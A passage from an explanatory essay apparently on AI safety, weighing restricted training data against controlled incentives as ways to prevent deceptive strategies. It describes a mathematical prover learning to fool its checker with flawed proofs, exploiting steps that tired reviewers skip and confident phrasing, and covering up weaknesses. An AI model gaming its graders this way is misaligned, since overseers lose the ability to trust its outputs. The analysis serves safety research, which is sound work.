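Restricting the data doesn't change any of these payoffs, so it doesn't stop the prover from submitting flawed proofs, but it can keep e down. If the checker is a human mathematician, a prover trained on the internet may already have learned which steps tired reviewers skip and how much confident phrasing reassures them. A prover trained only on mathematics has to learn this from the checker's verdicts. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so it carries at most one bit, and a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes. That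 is far less information than a library of human writing contains, but still plenty for learning one reliable way to fool the checker.

If ignorance of people keeps the pass rate at 10% instead of 60%, a penalty of 0.12 points is enough, whereas the penalty for the better-informed prover would have to exceed 1.5. This puts numbers on Kumar and Garrabrant's point about independent checking. The less an AI knows about its reviewers, the more their approval is worth, and the less developers have to rely on getting the penalty right.

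### Control the data, the incentives or both?

The evidence favors controlling incentives over restricting training data as a way to prevent deceptive strategies. Without human data, the same training method produced bluffs in Stratego and useful hints in Hanabi, where the players were partners. None of the studies discussed here found that removing human data stopped deception when deception was still rewarded.

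Unlike incentives, restricting data can help against mistakes nobody has noticed. Developers can penalize flawed proofs only if they suspect that the checker has a weakness. If they don't, an AI that knows little about them will at least be slower to find the weakness and worse at covering it up. This makes restricted data a sensible second safeguard for a system that only does mathematics or designs materials, where human text may add little to the AI's usefulness. Its developers should still avoid fallible graders and hidden-information contests, since leaving out human data won't make up for either.

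The trade-off is worse for most AI systems, because they have to understand what people ask for. The biggest improvement that Tice and colleagues found came from adding text about AIs that behave well, which a strict version of restricted training would leave out because it excludes everything about AI. Developers can still filter out specific dangerous knowledge, but keeping these systems honest will depend mainly on what developers reward and how well they can check it.
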